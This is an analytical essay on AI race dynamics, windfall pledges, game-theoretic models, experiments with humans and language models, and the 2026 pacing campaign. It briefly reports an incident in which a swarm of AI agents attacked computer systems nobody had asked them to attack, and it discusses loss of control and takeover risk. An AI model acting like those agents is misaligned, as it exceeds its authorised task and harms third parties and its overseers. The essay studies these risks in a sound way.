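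The winner could also afford to fight the clause in court. In a 2020 critique later posted on a forum as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the clause for that year. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' bands, such a company would owe less, about $1.7 trillion in a $268 trillion economy, but that is still enough to fund a very long lawsuit. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, part of a series on the clause in common-law countries, argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise.

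Naming one or a few recipients could make a pledge easier to enforce, because they would have more reason to sue than millions of people who were each owed a little. A company could also hand over shares or share options now, which would be harder to take back than a promise of cash. But a pledge must be large to improve safety, and a large pledge gives the winner more reason to break it.

### Giving the loser a share

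Giving the loser part of the winner's gains reduces the pressure to race more than donating the same amount, because it raises the loser's payoff as well as lowering the winner's. In the example from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, giving the loser about 45.5 percent of the gains raises the deployment threshold to 220. To reach the same threshold by donating to causes that neither competitor values, the winner would have to give away 91 percent. The share the loser needs to receive approaches one half as the disaster gets worse.

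A smaller share may be enough if pausing makes a disaster less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the leader was ahead by 0.2 and C was 2, the leader paused and the laggard raced. When the winner had to hand over 20 percent of its gains, both paused.

Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to keep it. The loser would have to receive its benefits before the race ended, while it could still threaten to speed up, as in the exchange of technology for restraint that Stafford and Trager studied. Guaranteed access to the winner's AI is no more secure than a promise of money if the winner runs the system and can cut the loser off. Having its own copy of the model would make the loser's access more secure, but the loser could then modify the copy or remove its safeguards.

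## Changing how competitors understand the race

Competitors act on their beliefs about how much winning is worth, how dangerous speed is, what their rivals intend and who is ahead. These beliefs can be wrong, and researchers, journalists, campaigners and officials can change them without changing anyone's chips, money or skill.

### How beliefs change a competitor's choice

The RAND game can show how these beliefs combine. When the added danger lowers each country's payoff by 4, two careful countries can expect payoffs of 7 each and two that accelerate can expect 3 each. If only one accelerates, it can expect 6 and its careful rival 0.

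Let r be the probability a country assigns to its rival accelerating. The country's expected payoff is 7(1 − r) from being careful and 6(1 − r) + 3r from accelerating, so being careful is better only if r is below 25 percent. Both countries would prefer that both be careful, but if either thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other will accelerate, it will accelerate too.

More generally, accelerating adds G to a country's expected winnings, whatever its rival does. G is the increase in the country's chance of winning multiplied by how much more winning is worth than losing. Being careful avoids the added danger, c, only if the rival is careful too. A country therefore holds back if

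(1 − r)c > G.

| What the country believes | G | c | It holds back if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| Winning matters half as much | 1.5 | 4 | 62.5% |
| Winning matters twice as much | 6 | 4 | Never holds back |
| The danger is twice as bad | 3 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Both matter twice as much | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| Speed adds 10 points to its chance of winning, not 30 | 1 | 4 | 75% |

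The last row describes a country that thinks it is too far ahead, or too far behind, for speed to make much difference.

A country loses more by wrongly trusting a racing rival (it gets 0 instead of 3) than by wrongly suspecting a careful one (6 instead of 7), so fairly weak suspicion can start a race. But if the careful rival noticed and began racing too, the suspicious country would end up with 3 instead of 7, and wrong suspicion would be the worse mistake.

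### The case that race language creates the race

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, examined the dangers of describing AI development as a race and the dangers of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They thought the language had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI.

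In the RAND game, talk of a race affects countries' choices mainly by raising r. An official who tells Americans that China is racing raises r for the US government, and one who promises that America will win raises it for the Chinese government. Either country may then start a race that neither wanted.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later made a stronger claim in a 2026 book chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, about the story that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and use it to dominate the world. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the chapter concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

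Technology companies are prominent among those promoters. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they have spread the story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them support from their own government and possibly from other governments.

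Companies can benefit from a true claim, so their interest in the claim that China is racing to AGI shows only that it needs independent evidence. The public evidence mostly suggests that China is not racing. The Wire China reports that it does not appear to be, and Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that characterized the nuclear arms race. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so the evidence could change.

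It is harder to show that words, rather than actions, drive the rivalry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan, and the United States responds with harsher measures. China would probably object to losing access to chips whatever Washington called the policy. But race language may make such controls easier to justify in the United States.

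### The case that the rivalry is real

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owners a decisive military advantage and "complete dominance" over those without it. If that is right, a country that trusts a rival that is secretly racing could lose its independence.

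Aschenbrenner also thought that racing could make AI safer, because a "healthy lead" would let the United States spend some of its extra time on alignment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

American officials have used similar language. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan about winning the race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* observes that the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Treasury Secretary Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not.

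These statements do not all describe the same prize. The Wire China notes that the Trump administration has seemed more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor and more interested in keeping American technology dominant worldwide. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a race for military supremacy from one for economic supremacy. A government preparing for war would keep its best systems from other countries, while one that wants economic dominance has more reason to sell them abroad. This may help explain why Washington has allowed some advanced chips to go to China.

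The talk of a race reflects real competition. Chinese developers trail American ones by months, and American agencies accuse them of copying abilities from American models. An outsider who denied the competition would lose credibility with officials who see the evidence. But a country can compete for customers, or for military uses of current AI, without trying to reach superintelligence first.

Much of the argument therefore depends on what China would do if the United States held back. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race anyway. If that were certain, r would be 100 percent and the left side of the rule above would be zero, so no danger would be large enough to justify restraint. Advocates often take this claim for granted, although it needs as much evidence as any other part of their case.

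Rendall and colleagues also question whether a healthy lead would work as Aschenbrenner hoped. China might attack before the United States finished, and an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose, and in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. The White House accord of September 29, 2026 promises audits, which qualifies that last judgement, but it does not commit anyone to use a lead to slow down.

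### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the main premises of the case for racing but argue from them that states should not race. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know this and care most about their own survival.

The first danger is war. If an American project would make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing either. Secrecy could also work, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, which would leave the United States without the lead it wanted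 for safety work.

The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the country that built it.

The third is that whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could destroy the democracy the race was meant to protect.

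Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which each side holds back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer should get 2 and the other 0, but the paper's table swaps these two payoffs, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is more than 89 percent sure that its rival will race.

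Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer joint restraint. Joint restraint would still be an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If its payoff were 2.1 instead of 10, a state would have reason to race if it thought there was just over a 9 percent chance that its rival would.

They also give an example in which a rational state races. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, with an equally bad result, so it builds. If it put China's chance below 10 percent, it would hold back, even though the risk from its own technology was unchanged.

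The argument has less force for some of the people it needs to persuade, because a leader who expects to control the system personally might be attracted by concentrated power. The danger of war may also be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues note that officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may make them less inclined to attack a rival's project. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict.

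### The case that being first matters less

Someone who rejects the idea of a decisive advantage escapes the Manhattan trap but also has less reason to race. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They favour institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

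If they are right, a developer a few months ahead will gain little from its lead, because most of the benefits will come later, as others learn to use the technology. Katzke and Futerman likewise note that if AI spread gradually through economies, states behind the frontier could probably keep up militarily.

In the RAND game, this belief reduces G, the apparent prize. It may reduce c, the apparent danger, as well, because someone who doubts that AI will bring sudden dominance may also doubt that it will bring sudden catastrophe. The belief makes restraint easier only if it reduces G by a larger proportion than c.

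### What the missile gap can teach

The missile gap of the late 1950s is a clear case of a mistaken belief about a rival. The United States expected hundreds of Soviet missiles and eventually found four. Some of the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which would also operate the American missiles. Rendall and colleagues think the technology industry's lobbying on China resembles past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

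The mistake also had lasting effects. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the United States kept building long-range missiles after learning the truth and had more than 1,000 by 1967. By the time someone corrects a false belief about AI, companies may likewise have signed contracts and governments may have started programmes that are hard to cancel.

The comparison is weaker on how to correct the mistake. Satellites could photograph missile sites, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. The mistake would also be a different one. Americans in 1960 overestimated what their rival had. Epoch AI can measure how far Chinese models lag, but the AI debate is about what China intends to do, which photographs can't show.

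A country with fewer missiles could still deter an attack if enough of them would survive a first strike, but a country that lost a race for a decisive AI advantage would, by definition, have no such protection. Mistaken trust could therefore do more harm than it would have in the missile race. This helps explain why reassuring evidence about China may not reassure everyone.

### How people play the race

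A July 2026 study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, offers some evidence about how people respond to danger and to rivals. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, in which pairs played companies competing for "technological supremacy".

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who went furthest won a bonus worth £2, which the players shared if they tied.

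Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

| Maximum chance of a setback | People analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 onward |
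|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would be related to their choices in the race, but it was not.

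The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other traits, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

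#### Rivals and position

The findings about rivals and falling behind come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks.

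The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. The table, calculated from the study's most detailed analysis, shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe differ for a player one step further behind. A player who always chooses Safe falls one step behind an Unsafe rival in two rounds.

| Previous round | Difference in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
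| The player chose Safe, the rival Unsafe | 8% higher |
| The player chose Unsafe, the rival Safe | 16% lower |
| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

Falling behind was thus associated with more risk-taking mainly after both players had chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.11). After a player had chosen Unsafe, falling behind was associated with less risk-taking.

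The experiment does not test the effect of race language, because every participant read the same story about technological supremacy. Testing it would require giving some participants the same payoffs without the story. Participants also saw their rival's position and last move, so they had no reason to hold false beliefs about either. If people do copy unsafe choices, though, publicity about one developer's carelessness could make others less careful.

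### How language models play

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*) had language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. They also reanalysed the human data and reproduced the main estimates almost exactly.

Over the first five rounds of two-player races, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. People chose it 56 percent of the time, and three Gemini models 73 to 83 percent. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range.

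Pham and colleagues tested two smaller OpenAI models in larger groups.

| Model | Unsafe choices, 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

These figures are weak evidence on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the group grew, and adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions. Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and level of risk, and describe the results as exploratory.

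The effect of position was inconsistent too. GPT-5-nano normally chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). When the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed (50 percent when last, 63 percent when leading). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players who choose Unsafe move ahead, so more of the leaders are players who were already taking risks. The same problem could affect the human results on falling behind.

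The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Across seven models, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, although the payoffs stayed the same. Wording alone can therefore change how a model plays, but describing an executive as fond of risk comes close to telling the model what to do.

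A subtler test kept the rules the same and changed only the story around them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models chose Unsafe between 0 and about 33 percent of the time, depending on the story. But this effect disappeared when the letters for the two choices, P for Safe and Q for Unsafe, were swapped. The model also failed most questions about how a move changed the state of the game. It was responding to the wording without reliably following the race, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how an informed company or government would react to a new story.

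### When a warning advertises the prize

Warnings about AI can encourage racing, because a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds worth having before a rival does. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, presents AI as both dangerous and desirable. The passages quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* raise the question of what would happen if AI systems went rogue, but also describe leaders who believe they will "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop. In the scenario's happier ending, AGI is wonderful in almost every way.

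Sometimes the same person promotes winning the race and warns of its dangers. In 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published a letter that, according to Transformer, echoed the argument that America must win the race at all costs. The same year, he and his coauthors Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt warned in a strategy paper that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

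In the RAND game, the two effects cancel if a warning doubles both the apparent danger and the apparent value of winning. A country still races once its suspicion of its rival passes 25 percent. The warning encourages restraint only if it raises the apparent danger proportionally more than the apparent value of winning.

The effect of a warning therefore depends on whether it is about how powerful AI is or how likely developers are to lose control of it. In the forum essay on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would join a rival's restraint only if the chance of losing control were above 10 percent, assuming a disaster was nine times as bad as winning was good. A message that AI is twice as powerful may double both the benefit of winning and the harm from a disaster, which leaves the cut-off at 10 percent. Evidence that the chance of losing control is 15 percent instead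 of 5 percent would lead the developer to join the restraint.

Warnings that nobody can yet control a very powerful AI system should therefore discourage racing more than warnings about how powerful it will be. Katzke and Futerman argue that great power itself makes loss of control more likely, but an official who hears only that AI could defeat an army may not draw that conclusion.

#### Which effect is stronger

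The evidence is indirect and differs by audience. Among American policymakers, worry about AI seems to have strengthened the case for competing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about preventing misuse of advanced AI turned into concern that China would misuse it or reach AGI first. The United States then set out to help its own companies pursue AGI and to slow China down, beginning with the export controls of October 2022. This account cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of wider hostility between the two countries. Concern also led to more competition when the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who worried about AI, started companies to build it.

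*Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of the public in seven countries including the United States and China, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulation. On average, respondents also preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The link between concern and support for regulation is a correlation, so it does not prove that a warning would change anyone's mind.

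The difference between the two audiences makes sense, because a disaster would harm most people but most would not receive the winner's prize, so a warning gives them little reason to race. Campaigners may therefore achieve more by using warnings to build public support for a rule that binds all developers than by hoping one developer will slow down alone. If someone can enforce it, such a rule would also reduce each developer's fear that its rivals will keep racing.

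In the July experiment, participants made only slightly fewer Unsafe choices when the risk of a setback was much higher. This suggests that danger may have a limited effect even when the prize stays the same, although the participants were playing for a few pounds.

Outsiders can also warn about AI without presenting it as a contest with one winner. EA Forum's page on AI races notes that when public leaders and intellectuals describe AI as such a contest, the language may itself be hazardous because it is likely to hinder cooperation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, such as automated weapons and surveillance at work. Warnings about unfair surveillance would hardly suggest that the first company to build AGI will rule the world, but they would do little to prepare anyone for a loss of control.

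Outsiders probably have more influence over what developers believe about their rivals than over what they believe about the prize. A company can watch its own models improve, so campaigners' claims alone will not convince it that AI is weak. It knows much less about what its rivals intend. Independent reporting on whether Chinese developers are trying to reach superintelligence, and on how Chinese officials interpret American promises to win, could correct mistakes on both sides. It could also confirm that a rival is racing, which would make restraint harder.

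## Why the effects are hard to predict

Nearly every lever lowers the danger under some conditions and raises it under others, and outsiders usually can't find out which conditions hold. Competitors also respond to what outsiders do, and one lever can change the effect of another. There is only one AI race, so nobody can compare it with a similar race in which outsiders did nothing.

### Quantities nobody can measure

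The benefit of slowing down depends on how fast safety knowledge grows. In Gan's baseline, if every lab waits an extra month, the added knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108, while the longer exposure to existing systems raises it by 0.026. The net reduction is about 0.08.

That baseline assumes the period it covers lasts 18 months at full speed. If it lasts 9 months, the gain from knowledge barely changes, but the extra exposure raises the hazard by 0.064, so waiting the month helps only about half as much. If safety knowledge did not grow, waiting would make a disaster more likely.

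Nobody has measured how fast safety knowledge grows. Gan infers the rate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that government caps on each company's risk would cut the chance of disaster from 75 to 40 percent. The length of the period is also uncertain. Published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months, but there is a 10 percent chance that it lasts at least 3.6 years according to one forecast and at least 15.5 years according to another.

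Estimates of the danger differ just as much. Gan cites estimates of 75 percent by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for a period with almost no safety effort, 25 percent by the forecasting group Samotsvety for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. These are estimates of different things, and an all-out race should be riskier than AI development in general.

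In Gan's model, a shared rule on speed lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points if the race carries a 75 percent risk, and by 21 points if the risk is 25 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, three labs would not race at the assumed speed under any settings of the contest.

### When safety rules help and when they do harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that the value of regulation depends on how long the race lasts and how risky it is. It simulates a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers advance s times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of safety, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings.

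In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything developers earn on the way. Suppose two safe developers earn 1 each per unit of time. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and can expect s(1 − p) each, so both are better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize and can expect 2s(1 − p), while the rival gets nothing. A developer that is equally likely to face either kind of rival therefore expects 0.5 from being safe and 1.5s(1 − p) from being unsafe. Safety is the better choice, and tends to spread through the population, only if

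p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When cutting safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are risks of 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers cut safety even though they would all earn more if none did, so a rule requiring safety would help them. Above 78 percent they mostly choose safety without a rule, and below 33 percent a rule would reduce their earnings. If cutting safety tripled a developer's speed, the thresholds would rise to 67 and 89 percent, and a rule that raised earnings at a 50 percent risk would then reduce them.

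In a long race, the prize is distant, so earnings along the way matter more. In the paper's main example, two developers share 4 in each round, and safety costs each developer 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones can expect 2(1 − p) each, so safety is better for both only if p is above 50 percent. The table shows the effect of requiring safety when s is 1.5 and developers who skip safety are seldom caught.

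| Chance of a setback | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Lowers developers' earnings | Lowers developers' earnings |
| 40% | Raises developers' earnings | Lowers developers' earnings |
| 60% | Raises developers' earnings | Little effect, since most already choose safety |
| 90% | Little effect, since most already choose safety | Little effect, since most already choose safety |

These results are based only on developers' earnings. Han and colleagues find that the short-race thresholds are the same if a setback also hits the other developers, but they do not count losses to the public. A rule that reduces developers' earnings could still be worthwhile if a setback would harm millions of people.

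Real people may also respond less sharply to risk than the simulated developers do, as the July 2026 experiment on falling behind suggests.

### Levers that change each other's effects

Outsiders may take several of these measures at once. Suppose one outsider persuades five teams to merge into two, and another makes every team's capability public. The table shows the chance of disaster, in percent, in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5 and two values of µ, the importance of capability.

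| | Five teams, each knows only its own capability | Two teams, each knows only its own | Five teams, all capabilities public | Two teams, all capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2 | 44 | 19 | 45 | 23 |
| µ = 4 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 27 | 12 |

At µ = 2, the two changes together lower the risk from 44 to 23 percent, but the merger would lower it further if capabilities stayed private. At µ = 4, the two changes together raise the risk from 4 to 12 percent. The combination becomes harmful once µ rises above about 3, and nobody knows how to measure µ for real developers.

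The effect of a merger at µ = 4 also depends on whether the teams know each other's capabilities. The merger raises the risk slightly if capabilities are private but cuts it from 27 to 12 percent if they are public. The risk falls in the public case because the average lead doubles from 0.67 to 1.33, and a leader that can see it is ahead by at least 0.5 takes full precautions. A competition authority that ignored another agency's plans to publish test results could therefore misjudge whether a merger would make the race safer.

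### Disagreement about where the danger comes from

The models also differ on which developers can cause a disaster. The table shows what happens if one developer takes more care, or slows down, and its rivals do not respond.

| Model | Source of the danger | Effect of one developer's extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's AI | Lowers the risk only if that developer wins |
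| Polborn | The least careful developer | None, unless that developer was the least careful |
| Gan | Research at every lab | Removes part of that lab's share of the danger |
| Fudenberg and Koh (September) | The most capable developer getting ahead of safety knowledge | None, unless that developer leads |
| Han and colleagues (main version) | Each developer's own unsafe choices | Protects only that developer |

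In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Developers can evidently cause harm before anyone has won the race, which the 2013 model leaves out. But the damage was small, so these incidents do not show whether a catastrophe would come from the leader or the least careful developer, or could come from any developer.

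### The pacing campaign of 2026

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called on AI developers to advance capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The reasons given were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI incident suggested what a more capable swarm might do. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

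The essay proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law made that difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, soon said that the company would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift toward safety to have downsides but thought it worthwhile. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support. In their open letter on pacing, the computer scientists asked the US government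 to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

Critics questioned who would benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Others warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies.

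On September 29, the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies that signed promised internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although its text allows that some of these steps might later become law.

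The government did not aim to slow the companies down. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

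The third step had a mixed reception. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down such calls despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. But the White House moved toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### What the models predicted

Gan, writing in November, does not expect the accord or a voluntary pledge on speed to slow the race, because each lab could still improve its chances by going faster. The table compares restraint by one lab with a rule that binds all three labs, starting from the baseline of 50 percent research and 75 percent risk.

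| Limit on research (% of computing power) | Rivals' share if only one lab adopts the limit (%) | Risk if only one lab adopts it (%) | Risk if every lab must (%) | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 | 30 |

One of three labs acting alone thus achieves somewhat less than a third of what a common rule would, even though its rivals also slow down. It is less certain how rivals would respond to a small delay, because Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up.

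Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, finished five days before the accord, models firms that race when danger is low and pace themselves when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Public statements of support could matter most there, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, but firms could still race even if safety advances almost as fast as capability could.

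This prediction is hard to test. A continuing race would fit low or intermediate danger, and a slowdown would fit intermediate or high danger, so neither outcome would count against the model unless someone could measure the danger separately.

### What happened by December

On November 30, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay also proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing more generally.

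Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in capability research. OpenAI echoed the Anthropic CEO's calls for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

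Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's baseline, finishing six weeks late lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 31 percent and raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 25 to 26 percent. For the lab, these two effects nearly cancel, but if all three labs waited six weeks, the chance of avoiding disaster would rise to 28 percent. This calculation leaves out any extra safety work done during the delay.

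Anthropic's delay is consistent with Gan's claim that voluntary restraint does not last, because a lab already moving at the speed it prefers loses almost nothing from a short delay, whatever its motive. A voluntary slowdown of a year or more would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

METR found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this does not show whether the campaign changed anyone's speed either, because the comparison begins long before the September essay and ends before the training delay. It does show that Anthropic had sped up considerably by the time it began to hold back.

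Leading AI developers still seemed far from adopting a common rule. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and describes how hard it would be to get all the leading developers to agree on one.

Britain proposed a wider agreement on the day of Amodei's second essay. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. China belongs to the G20, so the compact could reach developers that the White House accord does not. But none of the four subjects is a limit on speed, so in Gan's model the compact would leave the incentive to race in place.

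### What followed the campaign and what it caused

All these events came after the September essay, but some of them might have happened without it.

| Event | Evidence that the campaign caused it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI promised access for evaluators | Strong, because Altman presented it as matching Anthropic's commitment |
| Hassabis supported pacing | Weak, because Hassabis had already favoured a conditional pause in January |
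| Three labs worked on a standards body | Weak, because OpenAI described the work as under way by September 15 |
| Six companies signed the accord | Indirect, because it resembles the essay's first step but also suits a government that prefers voluntary measures |
| Anthropic delayed training | Unclear, because the company made the decision itself and had already accepted the case for pacing |
| Britain proposed the Manchester Compact | None beyond the timing |

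Even the order of the essay and the open letter is uncertain. The essay links to a website called Pacing the Frontier, and Fudenberg and Koh cite the letter's signatories under the same name. The scientists' campaign was therefore probably already under way and may have influenced Amodei. He had also argued in an earlier essay for binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, so the November proposal for a law was not simply a reaction to the weak accord.

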